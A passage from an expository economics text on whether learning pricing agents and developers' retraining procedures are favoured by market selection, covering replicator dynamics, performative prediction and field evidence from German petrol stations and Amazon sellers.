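From about toss 23, the learner bets better than the fixed bettor, since 1/(2 × 23) is roughly 0.0216. But by then it has fallen 0.8 log units behind, and it doesn't catch up until about toss 92. Comparing current performance would therefore favour the learner about 70 tosses earlier than comparing total winnings.

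If someone clears the learner's tally every 50 tosses, the learner never catches up with the fixed bettor, even though its learning rule and the coin are unchanged. The learner loses 1.68 in each block of 50 and the fixed bettor loses 1.08, so the deficit grows by 0.60 per block.

The break-even point depends on how wrong the fixed belief is. A fixed bettor who believes 0.5 loses 0.082 a toss, and the learner overtakes it after about 12 tosses. If the fixed belief is 0.65, the learner needs about 500 tosses. If it is 0.7, the learner never overtakes the fixed bettor, because it keeps losing ground, though less and less, while learning what the fixed bettor already assumes.

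A learning rule loses more when it is more flexible than it needs to be. Suppose another learner keeps two tallies, one for tosses that follow heads and one for tosses that follow tails, in case each toss depends on the one before. The tosses are independent, so the extra tally doesn't improve its predictions, and after 500 tosses this learner has lost about 4.9 log units instead of 2.8. Blume and Easley find this disadvantage for Bayesians with more numbers to estimate.

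These figures are averages, and single runs vary a lot. After 50 tosses the learner is behind on average, but it is ahead if the coin has landed heads at least 38 times, which happens in about 22% of runs. A manager who ran the two once for 50 tosses and kept the richer one would therefore keep the learner about one time in five, only because the coin had landed heads more often than expected.

### Costly learning in a changing environment

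The coin never changes, so in principle a designer could find out its bias once and build in the right behaviour. If learning has any drawback, selection favours such a fixed policy in a world that never changes. It also favours a fixed policy when the past carries no information about the future, since there is nothing to learn. *On the Evolution of Learning* reviews this argument and a proposal by Stephens (1991) that the advantage of learning depends on how predictability relates to an individual's life history.

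Suppose the coin alternates between a 0.7 and a 0.3 chance of heads, with the same number of tosses in each stretch. The best fixed belief is then 0.5, which loses 0.082 a toss. A learner that knows when the coin switches, and clears its tally each time, loses less than this only if the stretches last at least 12 tosses. Clearing the tally helps because it discards evidence about the previous chance of heads. If the learner had to detect each switch from the tosses, it would need longer stretches to beat the fixed belief.

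Heller (2004), in *An evolutionary approach to learning in a changing environment*, used replicator dynamics to study when selection favours learners. In her model the game changes at random, and some agents can give up some payoff to learn the best response to the current game. Heller gives a condition under which learners take over the population in the long run, which can happen even if they are not the most successful type in any state of the environment.

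A learner can earn more on average than agents with fixed policies, even if it is never the top earner in any month. Suppose a market is sometimes busy and sometimes quiet. An agent with a fixed price suited to the busy market earns 10 a month when the market is busy and 2 when it is quiet. An agent with a fixed price suited to the quiet market earns the reverse. A learner finds the right price in either state but spends 1 a month doing so, which leaves 9. If each state lasts half the time, the learner averages 9 a month and the fixed agents average 6. The fixed agent for the busy market does better than the learner only if the market is busy more than 87.5% of the time. At exactly 87.5%, the 8 it forgoes in each quiet month averages 1 a month, which is what the learner spends on finding the right price.

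Heller also describes a temporary effect: after a change of regime, the learners' share can rise arbitrarily close to one, even if it later falls. Suppose the three types in the example start with equal shares and the market stays busy for seven months before it turns quiet. Under the replicator equation, the learner overtakes the busy-market agent one month after the change. The quiet-market agent now earns the most, but its share shrank so much during the busy months that it needs 49 months of quiet to overtake the learner. An observer during that time would see mostly learners and might mistake this for the final outcome.

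A policy can also handle both states without learning, if its designer foresaw them and the agent can see which one it is in. Such an agent charges one price when the market is busy and another when it is quiet. But every foreseen situation needs its own entry, and each entry may carry a penalty for added complexity. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* finds that, with such penalties, a simple fixed action wins in a single game. Across many games, a general rule of maximising some goal can be stable instead, if the penalty for each context-specific parameter is large enough. That rule need not learn, but the finding suggests why a short general procedure might beat a long list of fixed answers.

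In all these examples the environment does not respond to the agent's behaviour. When rivals do respond, a simple policy can win even if learning carries no penalty. Jost and Li (2018), in *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, simulated buyers and sellers who met at random and each named a number from 0 to 50. They traded if the buyer's offer was at least the seller's demand. After a fixed number of rounds, the simulation created a new generation according to what the players had earned. Simpler types typically had the advantage, because they tended to move faster towards an equilibrium that favoured them, and the other side then had to accept it.

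In their model, the selection interval is the length of a generation. If a generation lasts one round, no player can use its own experience. Even in longer generations, some adaptations don't increase a player's earnings. Suppose almost every seller asks for 25 and an occasional one asks for 26. A buyer who always offers 26 earns 24 from every meeting, while one who always offers 25 earns 25 from every meeting except those with sellers who ask for 26. Offering 26 earns more only if those sellers turn up more often than once in 25 meetings, and in a short generation a buyer may never meet one.

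Rivals matter in a similar way when firms compete over quantities. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe (2004), in *Imitators and Optimizers in a Changing Environment*, compared an agent that copies others with one that picks the best response to current conditions. The optimiser does better if the firms affect each other only weakly or if the shocks to the environment are large, but not necessarily if the firms affect each other strongly and the shocks are small.

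### How soon learning has to repay its cost

We can state the condition for the cases where rivals do not react. Let d be the profit per round that a fixed policy gives up by being wrong, and let C(T) be the total cost of learning over T rounds, including poor early decisions, deliberate experiments and computation. The learner does better if

d × T > C(T)

where T is the number of rounds that the agent runs on one unbroken history before the firm compares results. The selection interval sets an upper limit on T if new copies start without the history, and a reset lowers it further. In the coin example, d is 0.0216 and C(T) is ½ ln T − 0.274, so T must be at least 92. A selection interval of a million tosses would not save a learner that someone resets every 50.

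How a longer interval helps a learner depends on whether its losses from learning stop or fade, or continue. The coin learner's losses come mostly at the start, so a longer interval always helps it. The learner in the busy and quiet market loses 1 every month for as long as it runs, so a longer interval helps it only because it is more likely to contain both kinds of month.

The outcome also depends on what a copy inherits. If the firm copies the tally along with the betting program, two intervals of 50 tosses give the learner 100 tosses of experience, which is enough to overtake the fixed bettor. But the learner must first survive the comparison after toss 50, when it is typically behind. Under the replicator equation or in the betting market, its share falls to about a third and can recover, but a firm that keeps only the best agent may delete the learner before it catches up.

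Pricing agents may need far more time than this. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* counts Q-learning sellers as settled after 100,000 periods without a change. Those periods alone take 69 days at one price a minute and 274 years at one price a day. A seller may earn good profits well before it settles, so these figures are not break-even times. They do suggest that a quarterly review could come too early for some learning rules and not for others.

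### Firms that replace software by decision

In these models nobody decides which agents to keep. A trader's wealth grows or shrinks with the results of its bets, and the replicator equation turns higher payoffs into larger shares. But a pricing agent's profit goes to the firm, and someone there chooses how many products the agent will handle next. Blume and Easley are themselves doubtful about replicator dynamics in models that combine market selection with people learning from one another. They suspect that modellers often pick the equation "simply because it is there".

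The way a manager chooses which agents to copy can change which agent wins. If the retailer reviews its agents every quarter and copies only the most profitable one, the learner in the busy and quiet market loses its first review, because a fixed agent earns the most in any quarter spent wholly in one state. Under proportional growth, the same learner could have taken over. The replicator equation also assumes an infinite population, in which luck averages out, but luck can still affect the outcome for a retailer with ten agents.

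Unlike selection through traders' wealth or a replicator equation, the firm can also let an agent learn in a simulation or on old sales data, so that its early mistakes cost little or nothing in the market. It can then install the result as a fixed policy, which keeps what the agent learned but does no further learning. In the model by McAvoy and colleagues, by contrast, each new pairing starts from random policies, and only the learning rule passes from one generation to the next. A manager can also investigate why an agent lost money. If a learner is behind after 50 tosses, a log of its recent bets could show that it is already betting better than its rival, and a patient manager might keep it despite its poor accounts.

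Competition between firms can correct bad decisions within them, since firms with poor software earn less. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), a review of the economics, finds that this works only under certain conditions. Nelson and Winter showed that profit-maximising firms grow by reinvesting their earnings and come to dominate, but they held prices fixed and gave all firms the same technology. Once prices respond to what firms do, a firm's profitability depends on which other firms are in the market, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Dutta and Radner found that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt eventually, because paying out so much leaves them too little to survive a run of losses. Investors with mistaken expectations may also keep funding a firm that loses money.

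Selection between firms may also be too slow. Blume and Easley note that in a slow market, such as housing in a small town, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, so imitation affects the outcome more than shifts in wealth do. Pricing software could spread in the same way. A shop that sees a rival do well may license the same program long before losses would have closed either shop. The supplier may then decide for both shops whether the program keeps learning in use.

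## Retraining as a learning rule run by the developer

Suppose a developer supplies shops with a pricing agent that does not learn in use. At the end of each quarter, the developer trains a new version on the shops' sales records and ships it. The agent's policy is fixed between releases, but over several years the shops' prices respond to past results and may well improve, so the agent and its developer learn together even though the agent does not learn by itself.

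### From one version to the next

Write θₖ for the weights of version k and Dₖ for the data that customers generate while they use it. The update procedure is then a map:

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ)

The Q-learning shop updated its table with a formula of the same form, where Dₖ was one period's result and U was a line of code. When a developer retrains an agent, Dₖ may hold millions of results, and U includes the release test. If a new version fails the test, U returns θₖ and customers keep the old version.

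The combination passes the two behavioural tests for learning that we applied to frozen networks. Different sales records would have led to a different next version, and when last quarter's results help predict the next quarter's, the new version should earn more than one trained without them. But a rival that copies the agent gets only θₖ. To inherit the disposition to learn, it would also need U, which consists of the training code, the rules for choosing data, the objective and the release test.

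Each release is one step of this learning rule, so the length of the retraining cycle limits how much the developer can learn within a selection interval. A developer that releases every quarter takes four steps a year. At the five-hour pace that Cursor reports for its coding model, it could take about 1,750 steps.

### When a model changes its own training data

The bettors in the coin example could not influence the coin, but a price or a credit score affects what happens next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

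They describe this feedback with a second map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people produce while model θ is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Retraining picks the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the last model produced:

θₖ₊₁ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₖ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own data returns the same model:

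θ_S = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_S)

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and we can restate their example for the bank. Suppose a group of applicants defaults at a rate of 60% plus a fifth of the rate the bank forecasts, and the bank retrains its model on each version's results.

| Version | Forecast default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
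| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |

The forecasts approach 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. From then on, further retraining changes nothing. Customers and rivals could not tell the bank from one that had stopped retraining, and market competition based on results could not separate them either. The difference would show only when something else changed, such as the applicants' incomes.

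A stable model is not always the best one. If the bank measures its loss by squared error, a forecast of 83% does slightly better than the stable 75% (0.183 against 0.188). The higher forecast raises the actual default rate to 77%, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call the model with the lowest loss, counting its effect on outcomes, *performatively optimal*. Retraining does not find it because each round fits the existing data and ignores how the next model will change them.

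Whether retraining settles at all depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε measures how far the distribution of the data moves when the model changes by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around its minimum (mathematicians call a loss with γ > 0 strongly convex). The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If

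ε < γ/β

this factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. In the bank example, the distance to the stable forecast shrinks to a fifth with every release. Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the three conditions (enough curvature, a smooth loss, a weak enough response) can simply be dropped, since without any one of them there are cases in which retraining never settles.

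One of the counterexamples in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) applies to a school that gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half. In an extreme version, every student who gets help graduates and every other student fails. If the first model predicts a chance of 0 for everyone, they all get help and graduate. The next model, trained on that year's data, predicts 1, so nobody gets help and everyone fails. The third model then predicts 0 again. Real responses are less extreme, but the paper cites data from Wisconsin public schools in which the likelihood of graduating does jump at such a cutoff.

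The cycle disappears if the developer trains on all past years instead of only the latest one. The predictions then run 0, 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.40, 0.50, 0.43, approaching one half. The average squared error falls from 1 to about a quarter, even though the students, the loss and the retraining frequency are the same.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers any update procedure whose average regret, measured against the best single model on the same data, shrinks to zero. If the developer then picks at random among all the versions it has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however the data respond to the models. A single stable model, by contrast, may not exist, as in the school example, or may be infeasible to compute. The theorem does not guarantee a low loss, because it compares the mixture with other models only on the data that the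 mixture produced.

### Several developers retraining at once

When developers compete, the data each one collects also depend on what the others have released. Ride-sharing platforms, for instance, forecast demand to set prices, but passengers compare apps, so each platform's demand also depends on its rivals' prices. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) extend the theory to this case in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*. They define a *performatively stable equilibrium* as a set of models, one per developer, in which no developer would change its model given the data that the whole set produces.

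In the notation above, their condition for convergence is

ρ = √((ε₁β₁/γ)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γ)²) < 1

Each additional developer adds a term to the formula for ρ. If each contributes a ratio of 0.25, ρ reaches 1 with sixteen developers, so a procedure that is guaranteed to be safe against one rival may lose that guarantee against many. Farina and Perdomo show that their result for mixtures extends to many developers without this limit.

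Two sellers are enough to see the process at work. Each has no costs and sells

10 − 2 × own price + rival's price

units. At each release, a seller trains its agent on the rival's last price, r, and installs the price that would have earned most against it, (10 + r)/4. If both start at 6, they move to 4, then 3.50, 3.38 and 3.34, and converge to 3.33. Here ε and β are 1 and γ is 4 for each seller, so ρ is 0.35 and the condition holds. (The actual distance shrinks even faster, to a quarter with each release.)

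At 3.33 each seller earns 22.2, down from 24 at the starting price of 6, even though every update was the best response to the data the seller had. Each would earn 25 if both charged 5. Learning rules that lower profits this way can still spread, because a seller that kept its price at 6 against a rival at 3.33 would earn only 8.

### Who leads and who follows

So far both sellers have updated at the same pace. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when one side updates much faster. Strategic classification is the problem of judging people who adjust to the rule that judges them, such as loan applicants who open credit cards to raise their credit scores. Researchers had usually treated it as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds, and had assumed that the decision-maker leads.

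Zrnic and colleagues argue that whichever side updates more slowly leads. They call a decision-maker *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the people it judges and *reactive* if it updates faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers can try out emails until they get past it, so the filter's designer should choose it with their response in mind. If the developer instead retrains the filter every couple of hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the clicks they get in a week depend almost entirely on how the filter reacts to the new emails, so the spammers have to plan for that reaction.

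Their proofs require one side to update much faster than the other, so that it can settle on its best response before the slower side moves again. In the simulations, the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each one by the slower side. The slower side also has to take the response into account. It can do this without knowing the other side's aims: it releases a slightly altered model, waits for the response, measures the loss and adjusts the model in the direction that reduced the loss.

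Following can be better for the decision-maker too. In one example, people can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise the score a linear regression gives them, and the true effect of the features is 1. If the decision-maker leads, its loss rises by 0.40 and the people gain 0.40 in score. If the people lead, the decision-maker's loss rises by only 0.25 and the people gain 0.50. They shift by just 1 unit in that case, because a larger shift would make the retrained model give their features less weight.

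In the pricing example, let seller A update rarely and seller B often. B always settles at (10 + A's price)/4 before A's next release. If A allows for this, it expects to sell

10 − 2p + (10 + p)/4 = 12.5 − 1.75p

units at price p, and it earns most at 3.57.

| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both retrain on the other's last price | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
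| A updates rarely and retrains on B's last price | 3.33 | 3.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| A updates rarely and allows for B's response | 3.57 | 3.39 | 22.3 | 23.0 |

The middle row shows that infrequent updates alone do not let A benefit from leading. Without foresight, A ends up where it would have been anyway. With foresight, A raises its price because it expects B to follow part of the way, and both sellers gain. B gains more because it undercuts A, but this depends on the sellers being alike. *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly* (2006) finds that a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival does better by moving first.

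The release test can determine whether A ever discovers the higher price. Suppose both sellers charge 3.33 and A tries 3.50. Before B reacts, A's profit drops from 22.22 to 22.17. Once B raises its price to 3.38, A earns 22.31. A developer that tests the new version for a day may therefore reject it, while one that waits for B's response releases it.

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that five large online retailers of allergy drugs changed prices at different speeds. Two could change prices within an hour, one did so daily and two weekly, and the fastest retailers reacted to the slowest. The weekly retailers charged about 30% more than the fastest one for the same products. In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm also has the lower price, and it earns the higher profit. Firms that can choose their speed end up with different speeds. But in the example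 above, A charges only 5% more than B, so timing may not explain all of the 30% gap.

These retailers differ in how often they change prices, which is separate from how often anyone revises the pricing program. Brown and MacKay note that firms typically update the program less often than the program updates prices. A frozen agent that checks its rival's price every hour can follow changes in that price hourly, even if its developer releases a new version once a year. The developer's schedule determines leadership only over what stays fixed between releases, such as the formula that sets the agent's price based on the rival's.

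If a release does fix the price, as in the example, we can work out which procedure would spread. Suppose sellers meet in random pairs, each using either B's fast procedure or A's slow one with foresight, and two sellers with the same procedure end up at 3.33. A slow seller among fast ones earns 22.3 while the others earn 22.2, and a fast seller among slow ones earns 23.0 while the others earn 22.2. Whichever procedure is rare does better, so under the replicator equation both survive, at about 89% fast and 11% slow. But the slow procedure's advantage is never more than half a percent of profit, and luck could easily outweigh it in a market with few sellers.

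### What could vary between developers

Differences in update procedures can affect profits, at least in theory. The easiest difference to observe is how often developers retrain. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compares schedules ranging from weekly to yearly for weekly sales data. For daily data, its benchmark is weekly retraining, because few firms retrain such models every day. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025), a study of bidding in a German electricity market, estimates that daily retraining needs about 30 times the resources of monthly retraining, so it tested only weekly and monthly schedules. Retraining changed revenue only slightly, raising it with some models and lowering it with others. The test period covered a seventh of the data, so retraining could not add much new information.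 In a market like that, competition would have little to act on except computing costs, which favour developers that retrain rarely.

Two developers who retrain equally often can still retrain at different times. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the number of retrainings against the cost of each. On one difficult dataset, when retraining was cheap, its method retrained the right number of times but at the wrong moments, and did worse than methods that retrained more often.

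The choice of data matters in the school example, where the developer that used only the latest year kept cycling. The objective matters in the pricing example, where A's profit depends on whether its developer optimises against the rival's last price or its likely response. A developer can also have a standard for when results are good enough to leave a model unchanged. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies this in a model that resembles frozen agents with periodic releases. Players hold their policies fixed for an epoch, then may test whether their beliefs about their rivals fit what they observed. A player that rejects its beliefs draws new ones at random and adopts the best response to them. A player whose beliefs pass the test sometimes does the same, but less often the better it is doing.

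In the long run, the players spend almost all their time in outcomes that make the worst-off player as well off as possible, judged by each player's own standard. The least satisfied player is the most likely to try something new and upset the current outcome, so a player that is harder to satisfy can push the others towards outcomes that give it a higher payoff. A developer's reluctance to leave a good model alone could therefore be a profitable trait, and another developer could copy it. However, Wang and Wu prove the long-run result only in the limit where random experiments and testing errors become extremely rare, and reaching such an outcome could take far longer than any selection interval.

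### Can competition select an update procedure?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI agents: agents differ in algorithms, data and computing resources; developers adapt new agents from earlier ones; and more accurate or cheaper agents tend to replace others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which builds on that argument, predicts that many developers will make many different systems and that competition between these systems will determine which characteristics become common.

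The argument is weaker for update procedures than for agents. One procedure may produce a million copies of an agent, but a market supplied by five developers has at most five procedures to compare. If two of the five train on all past data and this makes no difference to profits, one of those two will still earn the most 40% of the time, so a single winner is very weak evidence that training this way is more profitable. Developers also differ in funding, customers and computing power, any of which may affect profits more than the retraining schedule does. And they revise their procedures whenever they think they can improve them, often before the effect on profits is clear. If a developer replaces this year's procedure with a very different one next year, this year's profits cannot make the old procedure more common.

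In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make a related objection to treating AI development as natural selection. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that it becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed from the top down. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs*, Boudry suggests animal domestication as a better comparison, since people choose which traits to keep.

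Dog breeding still counts as selection under Godfrey-Smith's conditions and differs mainly in who sets the criterion. Deliberate revision is also compatible with heredity, provided developers keep most of a procedure and change part of it. A developer might change its training data with each release but use the same release test for years. Competition could then act on the test, but not on the choice of data.

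Many copies of one developer's retraining procedure can also run at once. Brown and MacKay name several companies that sell automated pricing to retailers. If such a company retrains a separate model for each client, with the same schedule, objective and test but on the client's own data, a hundred clients run a hundred copies of one procedure. Their results can be compared with those of a rival supplier's clients, and a shop that switches supplier replaces one procedure with another without needing to understand either. If the company instead trains one model on all its clients' data, the clients share a single training history, and their results are no longer separate trials of the procedure.

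Copying of this kind provides heredity. Selection also requires clients to move towards procedures because those procedures earned more, but a shop may choose a supplier for its low fee or because the software works with its existing accounts. If the supplier retrains once a quarter, even a shop that chooses by profit will see only a few releases before its contract is up for renewal.

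## What pricing software in use is known to do

Shops can choose among hundreds of pricing programs to rent. There is public evidence that few of these programs learn from every sale, as the programs in much of the research on algorithmic pricing do. The best-documented kind of pricing software follows rules set by hand. Some programs predict results from past data. For programs that experiment on live customers or learn by trial and reward, the evidence is mostly suppliers' claims.

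### Four kinds of program

The simplest pricing software applies a rule that a person has set. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) gives an example from a product called Prisync, in which a seller's price stays €5 above the cheapest competitor's as long as it is at least €5 above cost. If a shop pays €52 for headphones and the cheapest rival charges €60, the program sets the price at €65. If the rival drops to €50, the program lowers the price only to €57. The program may change the price many times a day, but it follows the same rule until someone edits it.

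The second kind uses a model fitted to past sales and refitted on a schedule. Suppose the model estimates that the shop sells a + bp pairs a week at price p, where b is negative. Revenue is then highest at a price of −a/(2b), a formula that Wu and Zeevi (2026) use in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*. With a = 200 and b = −2, the shop charges €50. If next quarter's data give a = 220 with b unchanged, it charges €55. Its policy is fixed between fits, as with the agents that a developer retrains once a quarter.

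A bandit algorithm experiments while it sells, treating each possible price like an arm of the slot machines described earlier. It keeps a running estimate of what each price earns and sometimes charges one that does not look best, to learn more about it. Wu and Zeevi's sellers also experiment. They refit a demand curve after every period and add a small random amount to the price calculated from it, so the shop might charge €48.70 or €51.20 instead of €50.

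The reinforcement learners economists usually simulate also account for how today's price affects tomorrow's situation, for example by provoking a rival. The Q-learning shop works this way.

These labels describe how a program is built, which does not always determine whether it learns. For example, a hand-set rule might lower the price by 1% after each day without a sale and raise it by 2% after each sale. This rule responds to the shop's own results, and if demand drifts slowly it may well earn more than a constant price, so it can pass both of our tests for learning. A reinforcement learner fails both tests once its owner turns off updating.

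Programs of the same kind can also learn differently, and the difference can affect profit. Wu and Zeevi compare sellers whose demand model includes rivals' prices with sellers whose model ignores them. When both compete in the same market, those that include rivals' prices earn more in the long run. Competition could therefore select among such programs, provided that shops actually run them.

### What suppliers advertise

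Calzolari and Hanspach looked for products that can change a seller's prices without human intervention and found 185, from 130 firms. They recorded what each supplier claimed on its website or, where possible, in a trial account. Suppliers claimed that 101 of the products (55%) used AI, 74 (40%) learned about demand and 50 (27%) were in some sense self-learning.

The researchers could not inspect the software, and they warn that some marketing claims may be exaggerated. They also doubt that marketers always use "self-learning" to mean a program that works out its own pricing strategy. The 27% is a share of products, and without sales figures we cannot work out what share of shops use products marketed as self-learning. A few rule-based products could have most of the customers. Amazon, for instance, offers its sellers a free repricing tool that follows simple fixed rules. The survey does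 not include large firms that write their own software.

Nearly all the products are sold by subscription, typically with a minimum term of one month. Among suppliers that publish their fees, the median monthly fee for a small shop was €197 for products priced in euros and $75 for those priced in dollars. A dissatisfied shop can therefore switch quickly, so a program that starts learning from scratch has little time to recover its early losses. According to Calzolari and Hanspach, suppliers often train their software at least partly in a simulated market before it is used.

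A shop can also benefit from what a rival's software learns. Calzolari and Hanspach suggest that small sellers might use a simple rule to follow the price changes of a rival with more sophisticated software. The rival bears the cost of finding out what customers will pay, and the follower gets part of the gain. If enough sellers do this, the sellers whose programs learn may not earn the highest profits.

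### Documented uses of each kind

Legal cases provide some of the clearest records of hand-set rules in use. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled on a cartel of online poster sellers. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, say the sellers used simple pricing algorithms to coordinate their prices on Amazon. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, an online booking system for travel agents capped discounts at 3%.

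In 2011, the Danish company a2i Systems sold the fuel retailer OK Benzin pricing software that estimates a model from data. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a 2016 technical description of the software. The program gathers data such as a station's sales, its prices and its competitors' prices, uses a neural network to relate them to results, and then sets prices to meet the station's goal. The description does not mention deliberate experiments, and Assad and colleagues could not tell from it how the program learns. a2i may have refreshed OK Benzin's model from time to time, or the model may have updated itself continuously.

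The evidence for bandit algorithms is less specific. Some vendors in Calzolari and Hanspach's survey claim that their products run A/B tests, which try out variants of a selling policy and compare the reactions. These tests could be part of a bandit algorithm or occasional trials that staff evaluate afterwards. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, say that bandit algorithms are used frequently, but they support this by citing a textbook, not a seller that prices with such an algorithm.

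There are conflicting claims about whether pricing software uses reinforcement learning. In a summary of the petrol study they worked on, Clark and Ershov (2023) wrote that many pricing programs "will use reinforcement learning techniques", but they didn't name one that does. Two years earlier, they and their colleagues had judged a2i's description closer to "passive learning", which adjusts to past responses without experimenting. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner see little evidence that Q-learning, the usual choice in simulations, is widespread in real pricing. A product sold as self-learning could therefore be a bandit, a reinforcement learner or a regression that the supplier refits every night.

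### Petrol stations in Germany

The most cited field evidence of learning comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. They had every station's prices, minute by minute, from 2016 to 2018, but could not see the software, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from changes in behaviour. They used three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes on at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in mid-2017, when such software reportedly became widely available in Germany.

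Adopters might have differed from other stations in ways that also affect margins, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head-office support makes adoption cheaper for all of a brand's stations. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 9% on average. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In markets with two stations, margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both adopted, and did not change if only one did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted.

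The estimates changed as the study developed. Clark and Ershov's summary identifies adopters by four measures, which also cover responses to oil prices and local weather, and counts about 20% of stations as adopters. It reports that margins rose by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% where every station in a market of two or three had adopted. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner cite 28% for two-station markets. The general pattern is more stable than the estimates, and in the published version Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) still find that margins in these small markets rise only if all the stations adopt.

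Assad and colleagues interpret the year's delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to undercut each other, because simulated Q-learning programs can also take a long time to settle on high prices. However, a supplier could have released a better version in that year, or managers could have changed the settings after seeing their accounts. One supplier reports that 80–90% of station owners leave the default operation alone, which makes changes by managers less likely among its customers. A basic Q-learning program with no prior training would also have been short of time. To fit the 100,000 unchanged periods that *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* requires into a year, a station would have to set a price about every five minutes, day and night. A program with prior training or a more efficient learning rule could be much faster.

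How stations reacted to each other is further evidence. Once both stations in a market had adopted, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. If a station expects its rival to match every cut, it has less reason to make one. But a program could react this way without having learned to. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, points out that lowering a price after a rival does may be the most profitable short-term reply, and that most fully competitive markets show the same behaviour.

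A company can also write such a reaction into a rule. In 2015, Shell required each of its German stations to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes, for customers with a loyalty card. Two earlier studies found that this quickly raised average petrol prices, so a fixed rule can have an effect that looks like learned cooperation. Shell's rule does not explain the later rise in margins, since Assad and colleagues got similar results when they left out Shell stations and their direct competitors.

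It is uncertain whose programs the stations were running. A trade magazine reported that a2i's software had been available in Germany since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers it had never been active there.

### Sellers on Amazon

Researchers who study Amazon have also had to infer the use of pricing software from the prices. Chen, Mislove and Wilson, in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016), collected sellers' prices over time and looked for correlations between those prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner report the paper's estimate that by 2015 algorithms were involved in setting prices for about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products. Calzolari and Hanspach expect that the share has grown considerably since.

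Correlated prices are good evidence of automation but poor evidence of learning. A program that always charges one cent less than the cheapest rival will track that rival's price almost perfectly, even though the program itself never changes. A program that ignores rivals and learns only from its own sales might track their prices so loosely that a search for correlated prices would miss it. Frequent price changes are also poor evidence of learning. The average product price on Amazon reportedly changed every ten minutes by 2018, but a simple rule can change prices that often if rivals' prices keep moving.

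*Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that online sellers lowered their prices by 16.93% after they began to use repricing tools, and that prices in their markets fell by 9.67%. This is the opposite of the result for German petrol, and it is what we would expect if several sellers all use a rule to undercut one another. Pricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which raise a seller's price at regular intervals to try to get competitors to raise theirs too.

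Pricing software can reset prices by a fixed rule. Calzolari and Hanspach describe rule-based products that undercut rivals by a set amount and return to a high price at regular intervals. If sellers lose money in a price war and their supplier responds by adding a reset, past results have changed how the software behaves, but only because the supplier learned from them. Competition can favour the sellers with the new rule, or the supplier that thought of it, even if no program in the market learns in use.

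The effect of pricing software on prices may also depend on how easily shoppers can compare offers. In Amazon data, *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that the association between algorithm use and price becomes more negative as comparison gets harder. The study's index of algorithm use measures how much automated pricing there is but doesn't distinguish between kinds.

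### What competition authorities have learned

Authorities can ask firms about their pricing software. For its 2018 study of pricing algorithms, the CMA gathered information from companies that sell price-setting services and ran mystery-shopping tests on websites, according to National Technology's *CMA finds algorithms used for price fixing*. The risk that algorithms would collude without human involvement remained "less clear". Dorner writes that a joint report by the German and French authorities a year later questioned, at least provisionally, whether simulations of self-learning agents were strong evidence about real markets.

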